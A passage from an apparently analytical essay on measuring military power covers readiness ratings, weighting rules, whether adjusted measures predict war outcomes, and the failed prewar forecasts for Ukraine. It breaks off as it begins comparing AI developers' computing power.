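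The ratings still depend on judgement, even though the models are published. In the nuclear scorecard, the team rated China's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike as low in 2010 and medium in 2017, even though they thought an attacker could not be confident of success in either year. Both judgements can be right, since an attacker and a defender may each fear the worst, but another team could reasonably have rated 2010 as medium. The team also didn't build one model of the whole war, so readers have to judge how much a closed air base should change the results at sea.

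Another doubt is that the US Air Force paid for the study, which recommended more stealthy fighters and bombers and less emphasis on the Navy's large aircraft carriers. This hardly proves bias, since the team did the analysis independently and also suggested faster cuts to the Air Force's own older fighters, but it is a reason to want a second assessment with a different sponsor. Raw counts have the same problem, because a service that wants more ships can choose ship numbers as the measure.

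### The Pentagon's office after 2025

Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment until January 2015, and James Baker took over that May. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. His memo moved all the office's employees to other jobs and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

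The Pentagon presented this as a reorganisation. Its chief spokesman said it would rebuild the office to match the department's priorities, Bertuca (2025) reported the same day in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*. In October 2025, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form with a smaller budget.

The Department of Defense's list of senior posts, updated in August 2026, still records the office and its director's position as disestablished and does not mention a restoration. The two accounts may be compatible, because the list could leave out a smaller office with a lower-ranking head.

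## Measuring and weighting readiness and trained personnel

Whether American forces could defend Taiwan in the first weeks of a war depends partly on how many of their aircraft can fly at the time and how well the crews have trained. Force scores and net resources mostly leave out these factors. To include them, analysts must measure them and decide how much weight to give them relative to the size of the fleet.

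### Ready for when, for what, and with what

The usual framework for readiness comes from *Military Readiness*, a book on American forces by the political scientist Richard Betts (Betts 1995). The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* explains that Betts wanted governments to ask when their forces must be ready, what they must be ready for, and which forces must be ready.

A force can be ready to deploy without being ready to fight, and the reverse. In July 1950 the US Army rushed Task Force Smith from Japan to Korea, but it was not ready to fight and North Korean tanks drove straight through it. A fully trained armoured brigade has the opposite problem if no ship can carry it to the war for 90 days. *Get Real on Military Readiness*, a War on the Rocks article by a former head of US Fleet Forces Command, therefore defines readiness by the objective and the time available to prepare,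 and rejects the simple question "ready, or not?"

Betts also distinguished *operational readiness*, how well existing units could fight now, from *structural readiness*, whether the whole force has the right size and mix of units. Improving one often means giving up some of the other, because money spent on spare parts and exercises can't also buy new ships. Even within a single brigade, a big desert exercise improves the soldiers but wears out their vehicles. *Just in Case Just in Time* (2023), a US Army War College paper, adds that armed forces often can't keep every unit ready all the time, so their leaders have to choose which units can wait.

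In 2021 the heads of the US Air Force and Marine Corps argued in War on the Rocks' *Redefine Readiness or Lose* that the Pentagon had come to treat readiness as having units available to "fight tonight", with the units' capability secondary. The Saltzman Institute's *Richard Betts Military Readiness Cited in War on the Rocks* quotes their claim that this biased spending towards old equipment for "yesterday's missions".

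The F-35 shows the opposite mistake. Programme officials told GAO that the services had put buying aircraft ahead of building repair depots. The programme now wants $13.7 billion more than planned through 2031 to raise the mission capable rate from 44 to 80 percent by 2030. For a fleet of 800, that would mean about 290 more usable aircraft. *Military Readiness*, GAO's testimony to the Senate (Maurer, 2026), puts the full planned purchase at 2,470 aircraft for about $485 billion, or $196 million each. At that price, $13.7 billion would buy about 70 new F-35s, and about 31 of them would be usable at the current rate.

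This comparison overstates the advantage of repairs, because the average price includes development costs and GAO sees several risks to the repair plan. But even if new aircraft cost half as much and the plan achieved half its goal, repairs would still add more than twice as many usable aircraft as purchases would. War on the Rocks' *The Chickens Are Ready to Eat* argues that there is no technocratic solution to the choice between readiness now and later. That is true of the defence budget as a whole, since nobody knows when the next war will start, but some smaller choices are fairly clear.

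### How American units rate themselves

Hull, who ran readiness reporting systems for the Marine Corps before moving to the Pentagon, describes the US system in *Ready or Not* (2026). Every month, thousands of units report four ratings, each on a scale from 1 (best) to 4.

| Rating | What it measures | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: personnel | People available, as a share of the wartime requirement | 90% or more | 80–89% | 70–79% |
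| S: equipment on hand | Essential equipment held, as a share of the requirement | 90% or more | 80–89% | 65–79% |
| R: equipment condition | Share of the equipment held that works | 90% or more | 70–89% | 60–69% |
| R: condition of aircraft | Share of the aircraft held that work | 75% or more | 60–74% | 50–59% |
| T: training | Share of essential tasks trained to standard or, for flying units, qualified crews as a share of those needed | 85% or more | 70–84% | 55–69% |

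Anything lower is level 4. The unit's overall rating, its *C-level*, is the worst of its four ratings, so a unit with P-1, S-1, R-1 and T-4 is C-4. Units rated C-1 or C-2 count as ready.

The US Army developed this system around 1960 from one Germany used in the Second World War. The Germans had more than 200 divisions and wanted to see quickly which ones they could combine into a complete unit. Taking the worst rating suits this purpose because it shows what a unit lacks.

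Hull's example is an artillery battery with 6 cannons and 20 trucks. If every truck works and every cannon is broken, 20 of the 26 items work, or 77 percent, but the battery can't fire. Scoring the cannons and trucks separately and taking the lower figure gives 0 percent, which is the better answer.

However, this rule misses moderate shortages that compound. A fighter squadron that has 80 percent of its required aircraft is rated S-2. If 60 percent of those work, it is rated R-2. If it also has enough people and crews, its overall rating is C-2, which counts as ready, although only 48 percent of the aircraft it needs can fly (0.8 × 0.6).

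The fixed thresholds also make ratings change abruptly. A squadron with 7 of its 10 aircraft working is rated R-2. If 3 more break during an exercise, it falls to R-4, and if mechanics then repair 4 over the next two days, it rises to R-1. A unit with four essential tasks can never be rated T-3, because two trained tasks make 50 percent and three make 75. Units therefore often spend months at T-4 while they train their smaller teams, and then jump to T-1.

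The personnel rating is more solid but leaves out a lot. In one of Hull's examples, a battalion has 94 percent of its people but only 74 percent of its officers. The rules have a separate threshold for critical skills and an optional one for ranks, so a battalion of untrained privates would not pass. The rating doesn't account for cohesion, which Hull suggests estimating from how long people have served together. *Defining and Measuring the Construct of Readiness* (2025), an article in *The Military Psychologist*, examines what it means for an individual soldier to be ready.

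C-levels also can't show which of two forces is stronger, because they compare each unit with its own requirement. An infantry battalion of 650 and one of 950 are both P-1 if all their positions are filled.

### What the public figures show

Most public American readiness figures are below target. In fiscal 2024, 25 of the 27 types of Army and Air Force aircraft that Maurer reviewed missed their mission capable goals, 19 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

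The Air Force's average mission capability rate depends on whether it is weighted by fleet size. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years* puts the 2024 rate at 67.15 percent, counting each type of aircraft equally. Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025) gives the weighted rate as 62 percent, so the larger fleets must have done worse on average. Air & Space Forces Magazine had thought that weighting might raise the figure, because the worst fleets were among the smallest.

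A readiness rate also depends on which aircraft it counts. The Air Force's *aircraft availability* rate covers the whole fleet, including aircraft at repair depots or in storage, which the mission capable rate leaves out. If an air force owns 100 aircraft, has 15 at depots and can fly 60, its availability rate is 60 percent and its mission capable rate is about 71 percent.

"Mission capable" doesn't always mean that an aircraft can do its main job. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) points out that a tanker can count as mission capable if it can carry cargo but can't refuel other aircraft. The stricter *fully mission capable* rate excludes a tanker that can refuel other aircraft but can't evacuate patients. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. The Air Force's F-35A had the highest fully mission capable rate of the three F-35 versions in 2025, at 28.5 percent, but the lowest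 mission capable rate, at 38.6 percent, according to figures in Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*.

Flying hours are a rough measure of how much crews practise. According to CBO's July 2026 study *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*, the Air Force's later F-16s flew an average of 161 hours each in their 35th year of service, when 54 percent were available. At that rate, a squadron with 1.5 crews per aircraft would give each crew only about 107 hours a year. Hours also don't show what crews practised, since an hour of ferrying an aircraft between bases counts as much as an hour of mock combat.

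Shortages of people and of repair capacity can keep good equipment out of use. In a survey Maurer cites, 63 percent of Navy ships' executive officers said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors assigned to them. Only two technicians can do one type of maintenance on the B-2 bomber. Attack submarines, by contrast, have waited in port with full crews until a shipyard could take them. Submarines due to return to service spent 1,518 days waiting in 2022, though the Navy cut this to 166 days in 2025.

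The outlook for fighters is worse. CBO expects the American fighter fleet to grow from about 3,300 aircraft in 2025 to 3,600 in 2040, but with only 45 percent of Air Force fighters and 35 percent of Navy and Marine Corps fighters available, or about 1,500 aircraft in total. The forecast assumes that future stealth fighters will be as hard to maintain as current ones, though better designs could make them easier to maintain.

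### Three ways to combine the factors

Suppose Force A has 100 aircraft, 60 percent of them available, and 45 trained crews. Force B has 70 aircraft, 85 percent available, and 80 crews. Each force therefore has about 60 aircraft that can fly.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each factor (here, aircraft owned, the availability percentage and the number of crews) by a weight and adds the results. A *product* multiplies the number of aircraft by the share that work and the share that have a crew. A *weakest-link* rule takes the smaller of the number of available aircraft and the number of crews.

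| Rule | Force A | Force B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft owned | 100 | 70 | A |
| Aircraft available | 60 | 59.5 | A, barely |
| Weighted sum, 60% of the weight on aircraft owned and 20% on each other factor | 81 | 75 | A |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 68.3 | 78.3 | B |
| Product | 100 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 27 | 70 × 0.85 × 1 = 59.5 | B |
| Weakest link | 45 | 59.5 | B |

A leads on the weighted sum whenever aircraft owned gets more than half the total weight and the other two factors split the rest equally. That threshold comes from these particular numbers and from adding aircraft, percentages and crews as if they were the same kind of thing, not from anything about air warfare.

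The weighted sum is a poor choice here because aircraft can't replace crews. If A lost all its crews, its score would fall only from 81 to 72, just behind B's 75, even though A could no longer fly. A sum works better for things that can replace each other. In Hull's example, a plan needs 100 missiles but the unit has only 50. The plan still works if the unit has enough spare bombs to hit the remaining targets, so it makes sense to add up missiles and bombs, weighted by how many targets each can destroy.

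For aircraft and crews, the choice between the product and the weakest-link rule depends on whether crews can switch aircraft. If any crew can fly any working aircraft, the 60 working aircraft are enough for all 45 of A's crews, and the weakest-link rule is right. If each crew has to stay with one aircraft and breakdowns are spread at random, only 60 percent of the 45 crews, or 27, would have a working aircraft, which is what the product gives.

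Most air forces let crews switch aircraft, so the weakest link is usually the closer estimate. But when an air force spreads its aircraft over many small island bases to protect them from missiles, the true figure moves towards the product, because a spare crew on one island can't fly a working aircraft on another.

The weakest-link rule leaves out B's 20 spare crews. That is reasonable for a single mass take-off but wrong for a campaign. Suppose each working aircraft can fly twice a day and each crew once. A can still make only 45 flights a day, while B can make 80, so B's lead grows from 32 percent to 78 percent with no change in either force.

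The choice of rule also affects what a government buys. Under the weighted sum that favours A, ten more aircraft would add 6 points and ten more crews only 2. But A already has 15 working aircraft without crews, so new aircraft would add nothing to the number it could fly. Training 15 more crews would raise that number from 45 to 60, which would match B for a single take-off.

American unit ratings would exaggerate the gap between these forces. If each needs one crew per aircraft, A has 45 percent of the crews it needs and is T-4, so its overall rating is C-4, or not ready, while B could be C-1. But A can launch three quarters as many aircraft as B, so a commander facing A would be unwise to assume it has no capability.

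### Does training change results?

All three rules treat a crew as either trained or untrained, but a well-trained crew may be worth several barely qualified ones. The best-known evidence comes from the US Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Top Gun, which opened in 1969 after poor results over Vietnam. It taught selected crews to fight aircraft that flew like North Vietnamese MiGs, and those crews then returned to teach their squadrons.

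By the usual count, Navy fighters shot down a little over two enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat from 1965 to 1968, and about twelve from 1970 to 1973. The Air Force also flew the F-4 Phantom, but it did not change its training as the Navy had until the war was nearly over, and its ratio stayed at around two. This makes it hard to attribute the Navy's improvement to a general decline in the skill of North Vietnamese pilots.

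But the later Navy ratio is based on only about 25 victories and 2 losses. One more loss would have cut it from 12.5 to 8.3, and two more to 6.3. The Navy also improved its missiles and their maintenance in those years. It fought mostly near the coast, where a radar ship could warn its pilots, while the Air Force flew further inland and met more MiG-21s, North Vietnam's best fighters. Training probably explains much of the difference, but the ratios don't show that Top Gun made each crew five times as good.

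The effects of poor training can be just as visible. In 1944 Japan sent many inexperienced pilots to the Marianas, and the Americans shot down so many of them that they called the battle a turkey shoot. The Americans also had radar, better fighters and more aircraft, so this case is weaker evidence for the effect of training than Top Gun is.

Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting is free of these confounders, and it also found that a badly trained unit's formation multiplied American losses when the equipment stayed the same. But neither the simulation nor the air battles over Vietnam can give a fixed weight for a trained crew, because the effect also depends on how well the opponent has trained.

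### Why reports go wrong

Much readiness data comes from the people whose performance it is used to judge. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College found that Army officers routinely certified training they knew their soldiers had not completed, partly because the Army demanded more than anyone had time for. Hull, who has worked with several allied armed forces, says they struggle with a gap between the readiness their units report and how those units perform in major exercises.

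Reports can also understate readiness. A squadron commander wants to look competent, but a service chief asking Congress for money may prefer to look short of parts. Betts writes in the foreword to Hull's book that people in defence debates invoke readiness to support whatever position they already hold.

Targets create problems even when everyone is honest. The Air Force mainly judges its repair depots against a completion date that it revises after work begins. Maurer warns that this can hide delays caused by unplanned repairs. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) still found that delays had grown considerably since 2019, whether measured against the original or the revised date. GAO also found that F-35 contractors could earn part of their incentive fees even when fully mission capable rates were below what the services required.

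A rate can also improve without any gain in capability. If Force A scrapped 25 broken aircraft, its availability would rise from 60 to 80 percent, but it would still have only 60 aircraft to fly. The Navy and Marine Corps now set goals for the *number* of mission capable aircraft, which they can't meet by scrapping broken ones. Conversely, Hull describes forecasts in which a new capability improved over five years while its readiness scores fell because the service was learning what it needed.

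Readiness reports also arrive late. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, told Air Force Times that readiness is "often a lagging indicator" and that the 2024 figures were probably already too optimistic when they came out in 2025.

Secrecy makes these measures hard for outsiders to check. American unit ratings are classified, so Hull had to invent the data in his examples. The Pentagon also withheld the tankers' availability and mission capable rates from the public version of GAO's tanker report. That version says only that both tanker types missed their standards every year from 2019 to 2025. An outsider assessing a war over Taiwan can therefore look up how many F-35s work, but not how many tankers are available to refuel them.

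Data on rivals is much scarcer. Before 2022, Russian brigades normally had two battalions, although their official structure called for three or four. Hull considers this shortfall one reason for Russia's early failures in Ukraine. An analyst who counted ten brigades and relied on the official structure would have expected 30 to 40 battalions when there were 20.

Adjusting for readiness only on the side that publishes its rate biases the comparison against that side. Suppose the United States has 100 aircraft in a theatre and a rival has 80. If an analyst applies the published American readiness rate of 62 percent and leaves the rival's total alone, the rival leads by 80 to 62. But the United States is ahead if fewer than 77.5 percent of the rival's aircraft work. When the rival's rate is unknown, it is better to report this break-even figure and discuss whether the rival's rate is likely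 to be above or below it than to adjust only the American total.

### The Heritage Index

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, publishes one of the few regular public ratings of American forces that include readiness. The Heritage Foundation's *Methodology* for the 2026 edition rates each service on three things:

- Capacity is whether the service has enough forces.
- Capability is whether its equipment and concepts are good enough, and suit the enemy and each other.
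- Readiness covers staffing, training, and the age and maintenance of equipment.

The standard for most services is their role in two major regional wars, but for the Marine Corps it is one war. The overall assessment also considers supply ships, cargo aircraft and industry's ability to replace losses in a long war.

Naming a task is a strength because it answers Betts's question about what the forces must be ready for. Separate ratings also let a reader see whether a service has too few aircraft or has enough but too few in working order. But the two-war standard is a policy choice, and a force that could easily win one war might still get a poor rating. Because the Marines are held to a lower standard than the Army, a better rating for them would not show that they are in better shape.

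The explanation of the ratings gives no weights for the three factors and no rule for combining them, so it falls short of the standards that Carafano, a Heritage analyst, had set for such measures. Force A would do well on capacity and badly on readiness, and Force B the reverse, so two reasonable assessors could rank them differently. Assessors might also penalise a service twice for the same problem. Heritage treats two wars as a minimum because some units will always be in maintenance or training. An assessor might ask for extra aircraft to cover those in maintenance, and then lower the readiness rating because those aircraft are in maintenance.

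Equipment age is also a doubtful measure of readiness. Older aircraft of a given type tend to break down more, but CBO expects American fighters to be younger on average in 2040 than in 2025 but available less often, because more of them will be stealth aircraft. A better index would use availability rates directly, at least for the aircraft whose rates the Pentagon publishes.

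## Whether adjusted measures predict outcomes better than counts

Correcting a count for quality, wealth, skill or readiness takes a lot of work, and each correction can introduce errors. The work is worthwhile only if the adjusted measure predicts the outcomes of wars better than the plain count. Scholars have tested this on two centuries of wars and disputes, and have also re-examined individual wars that surprised forecasters.

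### Who had more, and who won

The simplest test is to take each war, note which side was ahead on some indicator, and count how often that side won. Beckley did this in *The Power of Nations* for wars and lesser disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. The side ahead on GDP multiplied by GDP per person won more often than the side ahead on GDP or CINC. Beckley also reran statistical studies from leading journals using the new measure, and most of their models fitted the data better.

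How much such a result proves depends on how often the measures disagree. Suppose an old indicator picks the winner in 56 of 80 wars (70 percent) and a new one does so in 62 (78 percent). If they disagree about only 14 wars, the whole difference comes from those 14, where the new indicator is right in 10 and the old one in 4. Tossing a coin for each of those wars would pick at least 10 winners about one time in eleven.

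Beckley therefore also studied four long rivalries in which one country had more gross resources and the other had more net resources: Britain against China, Japan against China, Germany against Russia, and the United States against the Soviet Union. The country with more net resources came out ahead each time. These are the right cases to examine, but the country with more gross resources was always either China or Russia. A sceptic could say that weak government in China and Russia during those periods explains the results, and that their low income per person was a coincidence. Beckley could answer that poverty was one reason their governments were weak.

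In the book *Military Power* (2004), Biddle found that material resources predicted outcomes less well. In twentieth-century wars, no standard measure, including economic output, population, troop numbers and CINC, predicted the winner much better than a coin toss. Biddle's regressions on wars and battles also found that numbers and technology explained the results poorly. But no dataset recorded how each army had fought, so Biddle could not include force employment in the regressions. The poor fit shows that resources leave a lot unexplained, but it does not show that force employment explains the rest.

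Beckley had challenged this kind of finding in "Economic Development and Military Effectiveness" (2010), which found that armies from richer countries consistently outfight those from poorer ones. His evidence suggests that the earlier studies found little effect because they measured the wrong resources. The two views may differ less than they seem to, since wealth helps pay for better training and education.

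### Letting the data choose the weights

CINC gives its six components equal weight. Scholars usually turn the scores into a *capability ratio*, one country's score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicted how military disputes end barely better than random guessing.

They then trained a model on the same data. According to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, the model takes each component of CINC as a separate predictor, so it can give soldiers more weight than steel, or give steel weight only in some combinations. It is an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several statistical methods. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates each side's chance of winning if the two countries fight.

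A flexible model can fit past disputes closely without predicting new ones well, so it should be tested on disputes that were not used to fit it. Carroll and Kenkel report that the DOE score predicts dispute outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. This is a big improvement, but the ratio predicts outcomes very poorly. If the ratio removed 2 percent of the error from guessing, for example, a measure ten times as good would remove 20 percent and leave 80 percent.

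The DOE score does not measure skill, readiness or morale. All of the improvement comes from combining the same six counts better, so the result is evidence against CINC's equal weights, not against counting. Counts may have predicted poorly in older tests partly because of the formulas used to combine them. However, nobody can calculate a DOE score by hand or briefly explain to a minister why one country scores higher than another.

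A better measure can change conclusions about why wars start. Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 earlier studies that had controlled for the capability ratio, using DOE scores instead, and most of the models fitted better, including on data held back from them. They also repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues and reversed one of its findings. In their results, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has most of the power. Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (*Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, 2023) built a similar measure for ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East, trained on the outcomes of civil conflicts. They also found that a mismatch between a group's military and political power was crucial to whether it fought.

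*The Balance of Power and War* places less weight on the choice of measure, because the common ones correlate strongly and swapping them rarely changes a study's results much. How a study records conflict can matter more. In a recent example from the chapter, which uses CINC scores for 1816 to 2014, the stronger a country is compared with another, the more likely it is to start a fight with it. When the same data record only whether each pair fought, and not who started it, very unequal pairs fight less.

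Both findings could be true, although the chapter treats them as contradictory and offers no explanation. Suppose 1,000 equal pairs have 10 fights a year, with each side starting 5, and 1,000 unequal pairs have 6, with the stronger side starting 4. Unequal pairs then fight less often, but strong countries still start more fights than weak ones. In either version, the balance of power barely changes the predicted chance of a fight.

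### The selection problem

All these tests use wars and disputes that countries chose to enter. A government that expects to lose badly will usually give way, so the most one-sided contests tend not to become wars.

Suppose 100 pairs of countries quarrel. In 80 of them, one side is plainly stronger and the other backs down. The remaining 20 pairs fight, and the side that is ahead on some measure wins 12 times. The measure is then right in 60 percent of the wars, which looks little better than a coin toss. If the other 80 pairs had also fought and the stronger side had won 76 of those wars, the measure would have been right in 88 percent.

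Selection also distorts the comparison between counts and other factors. Before deciding whether to fight, governments can judge each other's economies and tanks fairly well, but skill and morale much less well. Countries at a big visible disadvantage therefore tend to make concessions, and wars tend to begin where the visible gap is small or something hidden offsets it. This makes skill and morale look more important in the wars that happen than they would in a war between two countries picked at random. We would expect roughly Biddle's coin-toss result even if material resources mattered a great deal. Including disputes that stopped short of war, as Beckley did and as Carroll and Kenkel did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because countries choose their disputes too.

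Case studies often add a second selection effect. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) examines three wars in which a side far ahead on both CINC and GDP failed to win: Russia against Japan in 1904 and 1905, the United States in Afghanistan, and Russia in Ukraine. Russia's CINC score in 1904 was more than double Japan's, but Japan was better at getting its forces to the war. Steinback and Childs argue that measuring power by total resources wrongly assumes total mobilisation, when many modern wars end before an economy can mobilise. That is a good reason to distrust CINC in a short war. But they chose the three wars because the weaker side did well, so the cases can't show how often total resources are a misleading measure.

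### The forecasts for Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is the best recent test, because many people published forecasts just before it. O'Brien and Eliot Cohen, who had criticized NATO's optimists in 1988, collected 181 pieces of prewar analysis, mostly from think tanks and major news outlets. Many analysts wrote that Russia could surround or take Kyiv within days and defeat Ukraine's regular forces within weeks. *The Economist* thought Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003. The American government seems to have agreed. Senator Angus King later complained in a hearing that officials had told senators Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks.

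The totals on paper supported this view, but one much more relevant count did not.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Reservists | 2,000,000 | 900,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Russian troops at the border, Ukrainian active troops | 175,000 | 209,000 | 0.8 to 1 |

The historian Hew Strachan makes this point in a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's work, which NIPP (2024), an American policy institute, reprinted in part. The force Russia assembled had nothing like the three-to-one advantage that an attacker supposedly needs, though analysts had credited Russia with it. Nor was the force large for the ground it had to cover, since 175,000 troops along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres come to 175 per kilometre, including support troops such as drivers and cooks. Ukraine's size was a bigger problem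 for Russia than for Ukraine's army, which some analysts had argued could not defend so vast a country.

Net resources would not have improved forecasts of the war in Ukraine. In 2021 Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's, and its income per person was more than two and a half times as high. Beckley's formula multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so it put Russia ahead by more than 20 to 1. Anyone who used it to forecast a quick Russian victory would have been even more confident than someone who used GDP.

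### The adjustments that went wrong

The analysts Cohen and O'Brien quote often adjusted for quality, and nearly all of their adjustments favoured Russia. They pointed to reforms since 2008, newer aircraft, better-trained contract soldiers, sophisticated doctrine and strong electronic warfare. On readiness, they thought Russia could send 100,000 troops with heavy armour to a European crisis within 30 days. Strachan does blame some of the error on *The Military Balance*, which encourages people to begin with crude numbers.

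Some of these adjustments used good evidence about the wrong task. A RAND article from January 2022 noted that 92 percent of Russian air force pilots had recent combat experience in Syria, but that they had little experience of flying through hostile air defences. In Ukraine the air force failed to suppress those defences, so Ukrainian troops could move and fight back. The large exercises that impressed analysts were choreographed and included few obstacles.

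Russian commanders also struggled to coordinate their forces and keep them supplied, and the army retreated from Kyiv after a few weeks. Analysts had mostly ignored logistics, or asserted with little evidence that Russia had the transport it needed. They hardly mentioned corruption in the Russian forces. One of the few reports that did was also one of the few that strongly doubted Russia could succeed.

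Cohen and O'Brien partly blame the small size of the field. Between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the public discussion and briefed governments, and they largely agreed with one another. With so few independent opinions, 181 publications were much weaker evidence than they looked.

Some Russia specialists gave a different account. Participants in a discussion described by CNAS (2022) stressed that combat performance is hard to predict, that Russian units had falsified their reports, and that the initial plan was very bad. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) warned against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian military power from the bungled invasion. If the plan was the main problem, analysts might have judged the army fairly accurately and still made a terrible forecast.

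In April 2022 Russia put one general in charge and concentrated on the Donbas, much as in the better plan Dougherty imagined. It then advanced slowly, and in September it lost a large area around Kharkiv. This suggests that the army had serious weaknesses as well as a bad plan, though the evidence is limited because Russia had already lost many of its best troops.

### Underrating Ukraine

Analysts may also have been wrong because they looked at only one side. Strachan finds it more striking that they paid almost no attention to Ukraine's army than that they underestimated it. When Senator King challenged Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Berrier answered that his agency had been really focused on the Russian forces.

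Better information about Ukraine's forces was available. They had been fighting in the east since 2014, and British, Canadian and American teams had helped train them. But Britain, at least, filed its trainers' reports as records of defence diplomacy and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight. Several of those who disagreed with the consensus were retired officers who had helped with the training.

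If analysts mainly overrated Russia, NATO might need fewer forces than it thought, but if they mainly underrated Ukraine, the war is weaker evidence of how Russia would do against Estonia. If Marshall is right that power exists only relative to an opponent, analysts probably can't use the war to fully separate the two errors, since Russian columns would have looked more competent against an army that ran away.

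The hardest thing to predict is whether an army will run away. Strachan argues that Ukrainians fought so hard because they were defending their homeland in a war for national survival. Six months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Afghan army had collapsed after two decades of American money and training. The Ukrainians showed more will to fight than expected and the Afghans showed less, so an analyst can't correct for morale by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

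### What the long war shows about numbers

The war in Ukraine has now lasted long enough to test whether the side with larger totals eventually wins. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, which covers the war up to June 2026, puts Russian casualties at about 1.4 million, including 400,000 to 450,000 dead. It puts Ukrainian casualties at 525,000 to 625,000, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead. For much of the war, Russia lost two to three soldiers for every one Ukraine lost.

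Russia suffered two or three casualties for each Ukrainian one, but it began the war with about three and a half times as many people. Its casualties come to about 1 percent of its prewar population, and Ukraine's to about 1.4 percent. Attrition at that rate was therefore wearing out Ukraine faster, as a simple count of people would have suggested.

CSIS thinks the ratio then rose to nearly eight to one in the first half of 2026, largely because of Ukrainian drones. At that rate, Russia loses people more than twice as fast as Ukraine in proportion to its population. Russia was suffering 30,000 to 34,000 casualties a month and recruiting about 27,000 people. Its army may shrink by less than the difference, since some wounded soldiers return, but its advantage in numbers no longer guarantees that it can outlast Ukraine. The prewar comparisons covered tanks, guns and manned aircraft but left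 out drones, which by some estimates cause over 90 percent of Russian casualties.

The fighting has also come to favour whoever is defending. Russia seized about 115,000 square kilometres in the first five weeks, and by November 2022 Ukraine had retaken about 75,000. In early 2026, both sides' main offensives advanced only 50 to 90 metres a day. Russia lost a net total of about 400 square kilometres in April and May but still held about a fifth of Ukraine.

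So the forecast of a quick Russian victory was wrong, but a forecast that the bigger country would eventually win could still prove right or wrong. Foreign aid further complicates the test, because Ukraine has fought with money and weapons from countries whose combined economies are far larger than Russia's, and neither side's prewar total included them.

### Explaining a result after the fact

Once a war's result is known, almost any army has some feature that could explain it. Corruption is now a popular explanation for Russia's failure, and it probably harmed supplies and maintenance. But before the war, analysts wrote about corruption more often as a weakness of Ukraine's forces. If Kyiv had fallen in three days, Ukrainian corruption would have seemed an equally good explanation for Ukraine's defeat.

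Combat models allow the same thing with numbers, as in Lawrence's rerun with a higher German combat effectiveness value. Such a change can also make a correct prediction wrong. The Dupuy Institute's model correctly predicted the winner of a First World War fight at Mayache Ravine but overestimated the defender's casualties. Setting the German value to 1.5 brought the predicted casualties closer to the record but changed the predicted victory to a draw. An analyst who reported only casualties could present this as an improvement.

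### Forecasts made in advance

The obvious remedy is to write forecasts down before the event, with probabilities and deadlines, and score them afterwards. A common method is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Kyiv did not fall within 30 days, so an analyst who had given that a 95 percent chance would score 0.90, compared with 0.36 for a forecast of 60 percent and 0.25 for 50 percent. The score penalizes false certainty, which Cohen and O'Brien found the most remarkable feature of the prewar analysis.

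The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) offers the main defence of the experts, replying to Cohen and O'Brien that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is a fair excuse for their errors but not for their confidence, because if wars are that unpredictable, good forecasters should rarely give odds far from even. Their records would show how often they do.

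The formulas behind Beckley's measure, CINC and the DOE score could likewise each produce a probability for every new dispute, with the weights fixed beforehand. But wars are rare. The Correlates of War project lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, about one every two years. If two measures disagreed about as often as in the earlier example, it would take roughly 160 years to collect another 14 wars on which they differed.

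Forecasts of who wins are therefore too slow a test. Analysts could learn much faster by also forecasting events within a war, such as how many aircraft each side loses in the first week, how far an army advances in a month, or how many of its brigades arrive on time. These results are not independent, but they would show which part of an estimate had failed. In 2022, a written forecast of how many Ukrainian air defence systems would survive the first three days could have exposed the mistake about Russian air power before the end of February.

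## Comparing AI computing power: from chips owned to compute that can be used

Wars are so rare that it will take a long time to learn which measure of military power works best. But AI developers compete every day, and most comparisons of them start with compute.

Computing power is worth comparing because a developer with more of it can test more ideas, train a larger model and serve more customers, and because rivals can copy a published method much faster than they can build a data centre. Transformer's article *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "More compute means you can train a better model." Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

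Even if compute is the right thing to measure, the total depends on which chips are counted. Huang has argued that China already has enough compute for the best AI because it makes 60 percent of the world's "mainstream chips". *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that such a figure would include the chips that run car engines and washing machines. It estimates that China makes only about a million chips that matter for AI.

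### What an H100-equivalent counts

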